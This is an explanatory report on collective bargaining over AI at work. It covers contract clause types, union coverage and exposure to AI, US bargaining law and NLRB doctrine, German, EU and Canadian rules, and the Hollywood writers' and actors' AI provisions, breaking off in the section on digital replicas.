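# Collective bargaining over AI in the workplace

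## What does it mean to bargain over AI, and who is able to?

Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and an employer, or a group of employers, over pay, hours and the other conditions of work. When it succeeds, the two sides sign a collective agreement, a contract that binds them for a fixed term, commonly three or four years in the United States. Bargaining over AI means negotiating what that contract lets the employer do with the technology. The resulting provisions, called AI clauses, range from a promise to tell the union before a new system arrives to a ban on using one without permission.

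Unions have negotiated over new machinery for generations. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, found American contract language on technology going back to the 1940s. Some of it let a union keep a technology out of the workplace altogether, a restriction that was more common in the mid-twentieth century. Unions have also negotiated for advance notice, a say in how technology is introduced, and some economic security for the people it affects. Today's AI clauses have precedents in all of these.

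### How bargaining works

An agreement covers a bargaining unit, the group of workers the union represents, such as all the nurses at one hospital or the reporters at one newspaper. A clause on technology protects only the work inside that unit. If a newspaper buys a writing tool and hires a new team outside the unit to run it, the reporters may keep every right in their contract and still lose the work. Some unions have tried to close this gap. The 2018 agreement between the Teamsters and the delivery company UPS, which Kresge cites, gives unit members any new tasks that technology creates in their line of work, along with training.

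An employer accepts terms like these when refusing them looks more expensive. A union makes refusal expensive mainly by striking. During a strike the employer loses output and the workers lose pay, and the settlement depends largely on who can bear the loss longer. Hollywood film and television writers struck for five months in 2023 and won the first protections of their kind against generative AI, according to *The AI Revolution Is Coming for Your Non-Union Job* (Molly Kinder, Mark Muro and Xavier de Souza Briggs, TIME, 2024).

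Unions that are ready to strike seem more likely to have technology clauses in less famous cases too. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Members whose union had prepared to strike in its last negotiation were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause on automated management or surveillance. This is only a correlation, and a well-organised union may simply be better at both preparing to strike and winning such clauses.

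Most American agreements forbid strikes while they are in force, so a union has the most leverage when its agreement expires. An AI system that did not exist when the parties signed can reach the workplace two years before the union is next free to strike over it. This is one reason unions want clauses that give them rights during the agreement's term.

While an agreement is in force, the union enforces it mainly through grievance arbitration, in which a neutral person rules on whether the employer broke the agreement and both sides must accept the ruling. Unionised reporters at the news outlet Politico took management to arbitration over AI reporting tools that produced inaccurate material, and management dismantled the tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. In interest arbitration, a neutral person decides the terms of a new agreement when the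 parties cannot settle them. It is most familiar among police officers and firefighters, whom many American states forbid to strike.

In the United States, a union usually bargains with one employer at a time. In much of western Europe, unions practice sectoral bargaining, in which they negotiate with an employers' association and one agreement sets terms for a whole industry or occupation. Some governments also apply the agreement to employers who never signed it, which is called extension, so an AI clause can cover workers in a firm where nobody has joined a union. Sectoral bargaining also reduces the disadvantage a firm would face if it accepted a costly clause alone, because many of its competitors are bound by the same terms. The drawback is that a rule for hundreds of firms has to be general, so it may fit some workplaces poorly because their AI systems differ a good deal.

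### What each kind of clause can do

Suppose an insurance company with 400 claims handlers plans to install an AI system to read and decide claims. The table lists seven clauses the handlers' union might have in its agreement, roughly from loosest to tightest. All the examples are invented.

| Type of clause | Invented example | Effect on the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | A handler who loses a job to the system receives a year's pay. | Softens it, at some cost to the insurer |
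| Notice | The insurer must tell the union 90 days before it switches the system on. | Delays it by a known period |
| Consultation | The insurer must hear the union's objections and answer them in writing before it proceeds. | Delays it; the insurer still decides |
| Duty to bargain | The insurer must negotiate with the union over the system before it switches it on. | Delays it for longer and may change its terms |
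| Price on use | The insurer pays $2 into the handlers' pension fund for each claim the system decides. | Makes it dearer |
| Ban on replacement | The insurer may not lay off any handler because of the system. | Stops the layoffs but allows the system |
| Consent | The insurer may not let the system decide claims unless the union agrees. | Can stop it |

How useful a notice clause is depends on how much warning the employer must give and what it must disclose. Kresge reports that UNITE HERE, the hotel workers' union, negotiated 165 days' notice of new technology at Marriott. Other agreements specify what the employer's letter must contain, including an estimate of how many workers the new process will need. A union with that estimate and five months' notice can prepare proposals for transfers or retraining, but it can do very little if it gets only two weeks' notice and the name of a product.

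A duty to bargain is stronger than a duty to consult because the employer must try in good faith to reach a deal, though it need not reach one. If the talks fail, the employer can usually go ahead with its plan unless the contract clause sends the dispute to an arbitrator. US law requires bargaining in some cases regardless of the contract, but a clause can settle in advance any dispute over whether the law applies. Workers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, have a clause that requires management to notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools, according to Axios.

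Compensation and a price on use both cost the employer money, but they affect its decision to use AI differently. Suppose the insurer's system saves $5 on every claim. The insurer still has good reason to use it if it must pay $2 a claim, but not if it must pay $6, so a high enough price has the same effect as a ban. The insurer owes the year's pay in compensation only once for each handler who loses a job, and it owes nothing if it shrinks its staff by leaving posts empty as people retire or resign.

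Many bans on replacement also fail to cover attrition. AFT (2026), the toolkit of the American Federation of Teachers, reprints a memorandum at Eastern Illinois University under which the university may not eliminate union-represented positions "through layoffs" as "a direct result" of using generative AI. Under that wording, the university could still leave a vacancy unfilled. The union would also have to show that AI, rather than a fall in enrolment or a budget cut, was the direct cause of a layoff. Even so, such a ban can strongly discourage an employer from buying a system whose whole return would come from cutting staff.

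Consent is the only type of clause in the table that lets someone refuse the system outright, and its effect depends on who holds that power. A union can trade it for any of the other clauses, including a price on use. An individual worker can refuse only for themselves. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, has won a rule that producers may not replace an actor with an AI replica without that actor's consent. The rule protects an actor who refuses, but the producer can still look for another who will agree.

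### Replacing, assisting and managing workers

Employers use AI at work in three broad ways, and a clause written for one may not cover the others. The insurer's system could replace claims handlers by deciding claims alone, assist them by drafting letters that they correct and sign, or manage them by counting how many claims each closes in an hour and using the result to set next week's shifts. The ban on layoffs in the table would not restrict how closely the insurer monitors its handlers, and a limit on monitoring would not protect their jobs.

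Assisting workers is hard to separate from replacing them in practice. A drafting tool that lets 300 handlers do the work of 400 assists those 300, but it could also let the employer cut the other 100 jobs. Clauses promising that AI will "support" workers, such as those at ZeniMax and Eastern Illinois, therefore depend heavily on what else the agreement says about headcount and workload.

AI that manages workers has a longer history in contracts, because unions were bargaining over cameras, tracking devices and scheduling software well before chatbots. Kresge treats it separately from the decision to adopt a technology and from how it is introduced. In a 2024 survey by Hertel-Fernandez, 69 percent of American workers reported at least one form of electronic monitoring. In the 2025 survey, 38 percent of union members reported a contract clause on automated management or surveillance, most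 often a duty to notify workers. Another 42 percent did not know whether they had one. These figures reflect what members believe is in their contracts, and a count of the contracts themselves might differ.

### Who has an agreement

None of these clauses is available to a worker without a union. In 2025 unions represented 16.5 million American wage and salary workers, or 11.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Of these, 14.7 million were union members and 1.8 million were nonmembers whose jobs fall under a union contract. The rate was much higher in the public sector, at 36.4 percent, than in the private sector, at 6.8 percent.

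| US workers, 2025 | Share whom unions represent |
|---|---|
| Education, training and library occupations | 35.9% |
| Construction and extraction occupations | 17.4% |
| All wage and salary workers | 11.2% |
| Office and administrative support occupations | 9.9% |
| Legal occupations | 8.5% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations | 7.6% |
| Business and financial operations occupations | 5.8% |
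| Computer and mathematical occupations | 4.4% |
| Finance (an industry, whatever the worker's occupation) | 1.1% |

The Bureau has no data for October 2025, when a government shutdown stopped its survey. The figures for small groups are based on few respondents, so a one-point difference between two rows means little. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by these limitations.

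The pattern looks worse for bargaining when compared with measures of exposure to AI, meaning how much of an occupation's work a large language model could in principle speed up or take over. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives average exposure scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 22 groups of occupations. Computer and mathematical work has the highest score, 0.741, and unions represent 4.4 percent of the people who do it. Construction and extraction has the lowest, 0.069, with union coverage about four times as high. In their TIME essay, Kinder, Muro and de Souza Briggs called this the "Great Mismatch" and put representation at as little as 1 percent in the sectors that generative AI is likely to change most.

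Going without a union may be tolerable for highly paid software engineers, but clerical workers are in a weaker position. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, counted 37.1 million Americans in highly exposed jobs and judged that 26.5 million of them were in occupations with a high average capacity to manage a change of job. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical work, had little such capacity. Compensation and retraining clauses would help this group most, yet unions represent only about one in ten office and administrative workers, leaving some 14 million without an agreement.

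Exposure measures what AI could do, and employers may be slow to act on it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory had compared the tasks AI could perform with records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work, and found actual use far below the potential in most sectors. Use may have grown since then. But if many exposed workplaces have yet to adopt AI on any scale, notice and bargaining clauses could still cover its introduction there, provided the workers had a union to negotiate them.

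Government is the largest exception to this mismatch. Public employers have many clerical and professional staff whose work is exposed to AI, and unions represent more than a third of the public workforce. Teachers and lecturers are also well covered. But for AI that monitors and manages workers, Hertel-Fernandez found a mismatch even among those who have unions. Retail and manufacturing workers reported above-average electronic monitoring, but union members in those two industries were among the least likely to report a clause on it. He could compare only nine industries, so this is suggestive at best.

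Coverage is far higher in some other rich countries. Collective agreements covered 33.6 percent of employees across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2023/24, down from 47 percent in 1985, according to its *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Only 15 percent of employees were union members, but in most countries an employer who signs an agreement must apply it to all its staff. The OECD finds that coverage is both high and stable only where employers bargain jointly, mainly by sector. In some cases, the government also extends agreements to employers that didn't sign them.

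National coverage figures in Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage* (2026) range from 100 percent in Belgium to 11.6 percent in Poland, which is about the American level. France is at 98 percent, Spain at 92.1 percent and Germany at 49 percent. The list excludes the Nordic countries, Austria and Italy, which have no national minimum wage. The OECD warns that a high rate can conceal weak bargaining power, or expired agreements whose terms remain legally valid. An agreement that nobody has renegotiated for years is unlikely to mention AI.

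Even where the national coverage rate is high, agreements may not reach the workers most exposed to AI. WageIndicator's *Netherlands* (2025) reports official statistics showing that collective agreements covered 72.5 percent of Dutch employees in 2024. Coverage was 99 percent in public administration but 17.4 percent in specialist business services, where much of the work is done on a computer.

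## When must an employer bargain over AI?

US law requires employers to bargain with unions over some decisions and leaves others to management, so having a union does not by itself give workers a say over AI. It is still unclear whether employers must bargain over replacing workers with AI. Neither the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector bargaining law, nor any court has ruled on the question.

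### Mandatory subjects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers. It excludes government workers, whose bargaining rights come from other statutes, as well as farm, railroad and airline workers. The Act requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". These are the mandatory subjects, and an employer breaks the law if it changes one without first giving the union a chance to bargain. An employer can refuse to negotiate over other matters, such as which products to make.

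Congress did not define what counts as a term or condition of employment, so the Board and the courts have decided case by case. It is fairly clear that employers must bargain over AI that monitors workers, because the Board has long treated workplace cameras as a mandatory subject of bargaining. It is much harder to say whether they must bargain over AI that replaces workers.

Unions rely mainly on *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964). Fibreboard had dismissed its unionised maintenance staff and hired a contractor to do their work more cheaply, and the Supreme Court held that it should have bargained first. Levins and Osowski, in *Self-Driving Trucks and Labor Law*, an article for the employers' law firm Littler, pick out three facts that the majority stressed: the company's basic operation stayed the same, it invested no capital, and the contractor's staff worked under similar conditions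 to the people they replaced.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. He argued that investing in labour-saving machinery was a decision for the business alone, and that only Congress could give unions more control over automation. His opinion did not bind later courts, but it has been influential.

The Court drew on it in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over the fee the home paid, and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision. Where a decision costs jobs but mainly concerns the scope or direction of the business, the employer must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business. Bargaining can be a burden because a company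 may need to act quickly or in secret. The benefit was small here because the union could do nothing about the nursing home's fee. The Court did not decide whether employers must bargain over automation, leaving that to the facts of each case.

Since then, the Board and lower courts have looked mostly at why the employer acted. An employer that wanted to cut labour costs usually has to bargain, because the union could offer savings of its own, but one that wanted to change the nature or direction of the business usually doesn't.

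An AI system can easily do both. If an insurer's new system settles claims in two minutes instead of nine days, it cuts the payroll and gives customers better service. Kyriakoudes, in *Securing Workers' Futures*, argues that replacing creative workers with AI amounts to subcontracting, because it substitutes one source of labour for another. But Kyriakoudes expressly sets aside the objection that Stewart's opinion raises most directly, which is that AI is an investment in technology.

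That objection may depend on how the employer pays for the system. A company that rents AI agents by the month has committed little capital and can cancel, much as it could with a contractor. One that spends $200 million on its own models and computers looks more like the buyer of machinery Stewart had in mind.

The older automation cases help unions somewhat. When the publisher of the *Columbia Tribune* changed from hot-metal typesetting to an automated process and laid off half its unionised printers, the Board found that it should have bargained, and a federal appeals court agreed. In *Renton News Record*, several newspapers had to modernise to compete, and the Board ordered them to bargain only over the consequences. Both disputes predate *First National*. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the union in a later case about cinema projectionists. The cinemas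 had laid them off years after installing the new equipment, which made it hard to argue that the technology was the reason.

A test case on AI may take a while. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge in May 2025 accusing Llama Productions of replacing human performers with AI without bargaining. But the Board has a large backlog, and some unions have withdrawn novel cases because they fear its new members would set a precedent against them.

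### What the duty to bargain leaves to the employer

An employer that is allowed to make the decision alone usually still has to bargain over its effects, such as severance pay, retraining and the order of layoffs. This gives a union much less leverage, since the employer has already decided to cut the jobs. The penalties for refusing are also lighter. An employer that should have bargained over the decision itself may have to restore the work and reinstate people with back pay, as Fibreboard did. If an employer fails to bargain over effects, the Board usually orders talks and limited back pay, with a minimum of two weeks.

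An employer may still have to bargain over layoffs that it attributes to automation. In *Pan American Grain*, which Levins and Osowski describe, the employer cited its modernisation programme, but the Board found that falling sales had caused the layoffs and that the employer should have bargained. A company that blames AI for job cuts it would have made anyway could lose for the same reason. A union can also challenge layoffs without mentioning technology, as the Communications Workers of America did in 2026 when it accused Microsoft of laying off more than 400 unionised game workers without negotiating (Law360, *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*).

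Bargaining over an AI system gives a union time, information and a chance to change the plan, but only until the two sides reach an impasse, meaning that further talks would be pointless. The employer can then generally put its final offer into effect.

Terms in a current contract have much stronger protection, because the employer cannot change them before the contract expires unless the union agrees, even after an impasse. This applies even to changes that benefit workers. In February, the NLRB (2026) found that GE Appliances had broken the law by raising some employees' contractual pay without the union's consent. Similarly, if an insurer's contract with a union requires human review of every claim, the insurer must keep that review until the contract ends. Unions therefore have good reason to seek AI clauses even on subjects that employers are already required to bargain over.

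### How a union can give up its right to bargain

Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists matters that the employer can decide alone. Whether such a clause allows an employer to install an AI system without bargaining depends largely on how specific the clause has to be. One question is whether a right to change "equipment" covers AI if the negotiators agreed to it before any of them had thought about AI.

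A dispute over truck cameras shows how much the duty to bargain depends on the legal test. In the NLRB's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024), a waste hauler had a contract with a Teamsters local in Kentucky that let it "implement changes in equipment". In August 2020 the company decided to put cameras in all 400 of its trucks, including the five or six that union members drove. In each truck, one camera faced the driver. When a driver braked hard or sped, the system saved a clip, an outside reviewer scored it, and the company decided whether to discipline the driver. The company refused to bargain over the cameras or how it used them.

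An administrative law judge applied the "contract coverage" test, which lets an employer make a change without bargaining if the change falls within the ordinary meaning of a contract clause, even if the clause does not mention it. The contract gave the company a general right to change equipment, and trucks are equipment, so the judge found that the clause covered the cameras. He also found that the union had given up its right to bargain over their effects. In December 2024 the Board overruled that test and restored the older "clear and unmistakable waiver" test, which requires the employer to show that the union specifically agreed to let it act alone on the matter. The Board held that a general right to change equipment was not enough and that the company had broken the law.

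*Endurance* still appears to be the Board's rule, but may not be for much longer. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed a new member, which gave Republicans a 3–1 majority. *A New NLRB Majority*, a guide from the law firm Taft, says the Board by tradition needs three votes to overturn a precedent. It predicts that the Board will overturn *Endurance* and several other such rulings over the following 12 to 24 months. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026), the general counsel who oversees the Board's prosecutions, promised to argue for a return to contract coverage but told regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. The new majority overturned its first precedent on September 23, in a case about workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

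Some employers can already avoid the stricter test, clear and unmistakable waiver, by going to court. An employer that loses before the Board may appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which has rejected that test. The NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard* noted this rejection when the agency first abandoned the test in 2019. The court is also willing to overrule the Board on other subjects. Seyfarth's *Loper Bright Strikes Again* (2026) describes a July ruling in which the court struck down a Board doctrine after interpreting the labour statute for itself.

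Unions signing contracts now therefore can't count on the current test. When the Board adopted contract coverage in 2019, it applied the test to every pending case, and it could do so again. If it does, a union that accepts a broad clause today may have let the employer bring in AI without bargaining.

Carey also wants to challenge two 2023 rulings that limit when employers can rely on past practice to make changes without bargaining. If she succeeds, an employer that has replaced its software every few years could argue that an AI agent is just another upgrade.

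### May a contract reserve work for people?

Besides a right to negotiate, a union may want a clause that keeps certain work for its members. The Act bans most agreements in which an employer promises a union that it will stop using another company's products or doing business with it. Read literally, the ban might cover a promise not to buy an AI system, but the Supreme Court has made an exception for clauses that preserve work.

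*National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967) arose when carpenters in Philadelphia refused to hang doors that a factory had already cut to fit, because a clause in their contract reserved that cutting for them on the building site. The Supreme Court upheld the clause because the carpenters were protecting work they had traditionally done for their own employer, not trying to pressure the door manufacturer over how it treated its own staff.

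Longshoremen used to load and unload cargo piece by piece at the pier, but shipping containers allowed other workers to pack it inland. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) won rules that reserved for its members the packing and unpacking of many containers within 50 miles of a port. In *NLRB v. ILA* (1980), the Court told the Board to start from the work longshoremen had done before containers, rather than from how the work was done afterwards. The Court upheld the rules in 1985, although containers had made some of the reserved work unnecessary. The employer must also have the power to assign the work.

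Under this doctrine, an insurer and its union could probably agree that only people may decide claims, because claims handlers have always done that work and the insurer controls who does it. A clause requiring the insurer to buy AI only from vendors with unionised staff would be harder to defend, because it would not preserve any handler's work. The doctrine makes a work-preservation clause lawful but doesn't help a union obtain one. The ILA's current contract goes further than its container rules did and bans fully automated technology.

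### The insurer's case

Suppose the insurer with 400 claims handlers has two years left on its contract. The contract does not mention AI, but it allows management to "introduce new methods and equipment". The insurer rents AI agents that read each claim, check it against the policy and decide whether to pay. It plans to lay off 150 handlers.

The union should first look for other clauses that might apply. If the contract bars the insurer from contracting out claims work, the union could file a grievance arguing that rented AI agents count as contractors. If an arbitrator agreed, the insurer would need the union's consent to keep using the agents while the contract was in force. The argument may not succeed, because most such clauses were written with human contractors in mind.

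Without such a clause, the dispute depends on whether the decision is a mandatory subject. The union can ask for the insurer's business case if it can show that the information is relevant. If the savings come mainly from 150 salaries, and the policies and customers stay the same, the case looks a lot like *Fibreboard*. The insurer would have a stronger argument if it were launching a new kind of cover that pays out within minutes of a storm, which handlers could not provide at any wage. On the facts given here, the union's argument seems stronger, but it has no direct precedent.

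If the decision is a mandatory subject, the result then depends on the management-rights clause:

| What the contract lets the insurer do alone | Under clear and unmistakable waiver | Under contract coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Must bargain | Must bargain |
| "Introduce new methods and equipment" | Must bargain | Probably need not bargain |
| "Replace claims handlers with AI without bargaining" | Need not bargain | Need not bargain |

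The insurer's contract has the wording in the middle row, so under *Endurance* the insurer must bargain. If the Board changes the test, or if the insurer takes the case to the D.C. Circuit, it probably will not have to bargain over the decision, and it may not have to bargain over the effects either.

Even if the union wins on every point, the insurer can switch on the agents once the talks reach an impasse. Since the contract probably bans strikes, the union cannot do much to make the insurer keep talking. It might get better severance, a slower rollout or a promise to retrain some handlers. An insurer that refused to bargain at all could face an order to reinstate all 150 handlers with back pay, but probably not for years. In *Endurance*, the union filed its charge in March 2021 and the Board ruled in December 2024.

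### Germany and the European Union

In Germany, the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get its works council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Employees elect the council, which is legally separate from the union. German courts apply the requirement to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not plan to use it that way. An insurer's claims system that records which handler corrected which decision would almost certainly be covered.

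If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The works council therefore cannot block a system forever, but the employer cannot go ahead on its own at an impasse, as it can in the United States. Since a 2021 reform, the law presumes that a council needs an expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer has to pay for one.

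These rights have limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see what staff did in those accounts, so it was not monitoring them.

German works councils also have less power over job losses than over monitoring. When a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change that could harm them, it must negotiate with the works council over whether and how to make the change. The council can usually force the company to adopt a social plan, which compensates people who lose their jobs, but not to keep the jobs. The 150 handlers would probably get more money and more delay under German law than under American law, but they would have no guarantee of keeping their jobs.

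EU law sets a weaker minimum for all member states. A 2002 directive requires employers above a certain size, generally 50 employees, to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Employers must consult with a view to reaching an agreement but need not reach one. A separate directive requires consultation before mass redundancies, including on ways to avoid them.

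The EU's AI Act also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. As OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains, systems that carry out an employer's functions, such as deciding whom to promote, generally count as high-risk. But most of the Act's requirements for these systems apply to their suppliers, and the Act was not yet fully in force in November 2026.

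Individual employees also have rights outside bargaining. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, people can object when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a decision can still count as automated even if a human formally signs off on it. The same year, according to OnLabor, an Amsterdam court found that Uber's human review of driver deactivations was merely symbolic. These rules give workers without a union some protection, but mainly against AI that manages them rather than AI that takes over their work.

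### Canada

In Canada, the recent disputes have been about whether AI belongs in collective agreements at all. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU), negotiating for 14,000 hospital employees in 65 bargaining units, including paramedical staff, asked for a clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI. Ontario law sends such disputes to interest arbitration, and on August 17, 2026, a three-member board rejected the proposal, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board said the existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI.

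OPSEU lost, but the board's reasoning may help it later. If a hospital claims that an AI tool falls outside the article on technological change, the union can cite the award. The union did not get notice of every planned use of AI, which would have covered uses too small to count as technological change under the existing article.

Union representatives interviewed for *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) said that employers in several British Columbia industries had refused to negotiate contract language on AI. In talks that began in October 2025, the faculty union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology proposed extending the contract's language on technological change to cover AI, creating a joint committee to discuss the technology, and adding surveillance rules that would also require a human to review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. The employer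 rejected all three proposals. Chris Hudson, its vice-president for people, culture and inclusion, said that AI was changing too quickly for the two sides to agree on suitable language, and that the institute already had an AI council to oversee its use. The union was not convinced, but it had other priorities and settled without the proposals in May 2026.

Hudson's argument has some force against detailed technical rules, because a contract can last for years and a definition of AI written today could miss later systems or cover ordinary software that nobody meant to restrict. The argument is much weaker against a committee or a duty to give notice, since neither depends on predicting how the technology will develop. The British Columbia Teachers' Federation asked only for a committee, and its representative told Phan Nay that the employer would not even discuss it.

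Film workers in the same province already have such a contract. Local 891 of the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees represents about 10,000 people. Its agreement defines generative AI and requires employers to consult the union before deploying an AI tool. It also protects workers from liability if a tool they are told to use infringes copyright. Some of the language dates from the alliance's 2023 contracts with film employers. Crystal Braunwarth, the local's business representative, said that it still holds up but "definitely needs a revamp".

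## What do the Hollywood contracts stop studios from doing?

American screenwriters and screen actors won their first AI clauses in 2023, after going on strike. They renegotiated the clauses in the spring of 2026 and settled before the old agreements expired. Both times they negotiated with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios. The agreements bind only the producers that have signed them.

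The clauses ban very little outright. More often, a studio may use AI if it pays for the use, gets a performer's consent or talks to the union first.

### An AI draft cannot lower a writer's fee

In 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) demanded that AI not write or rewrite literary material, that it not serve as source material, and that studios not train it on scripts written under the guild's agreement, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The studios at first offered only annual meetings about new technology, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*.

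WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), the memorandum that records the settlement, addresses the first demand through a definition. Because AI is not a person, it is not a writer under the agreement, and nothing it produces is "literary material", the term for the stories and scripts that earn a writer a fee and a credit.

The definition protects pay because writers earn more for a new screenplay than for rewriting an existing one. Without it, a studio could generate a bad screenplay in a few minutes, hire a writer to fix it and pay only for a rewrite. Article 72, the part of the agreement on generative AI, prevents this. A studio that tells a writer to work from unpublished AI text must disclose where the text came from, and must ignore it when working out the writer's fee and credit. Using the text also can't disqualify the writer from "separated rights", which come with original work and include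 payments for sequels.

In an example in Article 72, a studio gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite. The studio owes Writer A the full minimum for a screenplay, plus an extra amount that applies when a writer starts with no assigned material. If the studio then hires Writer B to revise A's version, B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, because A's script counts as literary material.

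Suppose a screenplay pays $100,000 and a rewrite pays $40,000 (both figures are invented). If the AI draft counted as a script, Writer A would earn $60,000 less. Since it doesn't count, the studio pays at least what it would have paid for a script written from scratch. The studio gains only any time the draft saves and any ideas it provides.

Writers may use AI if the studio consents, and the result still counts as their own literary material. They have to follow the studio's AI policies, and the studio can refuse consent, for example because AI text might weaken its copyright. The studio can't require a writer to write with a program such as ChatGPT, though it can require software that generates no written material, such as a plagiarism checker. The ban on requiring AI covers only making its use a "condition of employment", and a writer who suspected that a studio preferred to hire people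 who volunteered to use AI would have a hard time proving it.

Article 72 forbids studios from publishing or exploiting AI text "for the purposes of evading" the rules on pay and credit. A studio could not, for instance, post an AI-generated story online just so that it could hire a writer to adapt it as published work. But the article does not expressly forbid a studio from generating a script and filming it without hiring a writer, and a studio that did this might be able to argue that its purpose was to make an AI-written film, not to evade the rules. Doubts about copyright may deter such a studio more than Article 72 does, and the agreement separately requires a minimum number of writers on many series.

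The guild and the studios could also disagree about what studios must disclose. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, includes AI-generated notes (a studio's comments on a draft) in the material that studios must disclose. But Article 72 requires disclosure of text that the writer must use "as the basis" for writing, so a studio could argue that notes don't qualify.

### Training requires notice but not consent

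The guild did not get its third demand, a ban on training, so the 2023 agreement did not stop a studio from selling an AI company access to its scripts. But both sides reserved their legal rights, and the guild and its members can still argue in court that training AI on scripts is unlawful. In October 2026, for example, WGA West, one of the guild's two branches, joined two briefs supporting the *New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WGA's *Know Your Rights*.

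The 2026 agreement doesn't stop it either, though the guild will now find out about some of the sales. Under the memorandum published by the WGA (2026), a studio must give the guild written notice of a licence that meets all of these conditions:

- the AI company is not affiliated with the studio
- the AI company pays the studio
- the licence covers literary material written under the agreement
- the purpose is to train a commercial AI system, open to the public, to create new outputs.

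The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The studio does not need the guild's consent, and the clause does not entitle writers to any of the money.

The clause doesn't require a studio to give notice when it trains its own model on its own scripts, or when it licenses scripts for a system only its staff will use. It also doesn't cover AI companies that copy scripts without a licence.

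Notice could still be useful, because the guild can't ask for a share of a deal it doesn't know about. The guild may not be able to publicise what it learns, though, since the studio can insist on a confidentiality agreement before discussing the licence. The two sides also agreed that the clause waives neither side's rights under the National Labor Relations Act, which leaves open whether the law already requires studios to bargain over such licences.

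SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, got nearly the same clause in 2026 for recorded performances. In 2023 the studios had promised only to meet with the union regularly to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for performances used to train systems that create AI performers. So after two rounds of bargaining, neither union's film and television agreement requires a studio to get consent or pay anyone before licensing past work for training.

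One likely reason the writers did not get more is that they had other priorities. The WGA describes its health fund as a key focus of the 2026 talks. It expects the deal to bring the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Both unions will wait four years to renegotiate instead of the usual three, since the writers' agreement runs until May 2030 and the actors' until June 2030.

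### Actors must agree to digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. A studio makes an employment-based replica with an actor it has hired for a film. An independently created replica portrays an actor who isn't employed on the film, and the studio might get it ready-made from the actor.

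To scan an actor for an employment-based replica, a studio must normally give 48 hours' notice and pay for the time as work. It must also get the actor's consent, which the actor has to sign or initial separately from the rest of the contract. The studio needs further consent to use the replica in new scenes, based on a "reasonably specific description" of the planned use.

Pay for a replica depends on how long the actor would have worked in person. If a studio hires an actor for one day and uses the replica in scenes that would have taken another four, it owes four more days at the actor's daily rate, plus any residuals (payments for later showings of the film). The studio itself estimates the number of days, but must do so in good faith. It owes nothing extra if the actor's existing pay would have covered the work. A studio therefore saves no wages by using a replica of an actor hired by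 the day, but it may be able to use a series regular's replica without paying extra.

If the studio wants to use the replica in a different film, it must get the actor's consent again and negotiate a separate fee of at least the union's minimum daily rate. It generally can't get this consent when it first hires the actor. The timing matters because people who need a job will agree to a lot to get it. A planned series of films, such as a trilogy, is an exception if the studio describes the intended use in each one.

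The consent may be part of the employment contract if the use is within the same film. Well-known actors can probably strike out a clause they dislike, but this will be much harder for an actor with two lines in one scene, whom the producer can easily replace.

Background actors, who fill out crowds and restaurants, have similar consent rights and some job protection. The agreement covers a set number of background actors in a scene, and a studio may not use replicas to meet that number. The rule does not apply to "tiling", in which a studio copies footage of a small crowd to make a larger one.

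In 2026, the union closed several gaps in the 2023 rules. The changes appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

The first gap was in the definition of an employment-based replica, which required the actor's "physical participation". Studios can now build a replica from footage they shot for the film, without scanning the actor. A studio could have argued that the rules didn't cover such a replica, but the 2026 agreement makes clear that the same protections apply.

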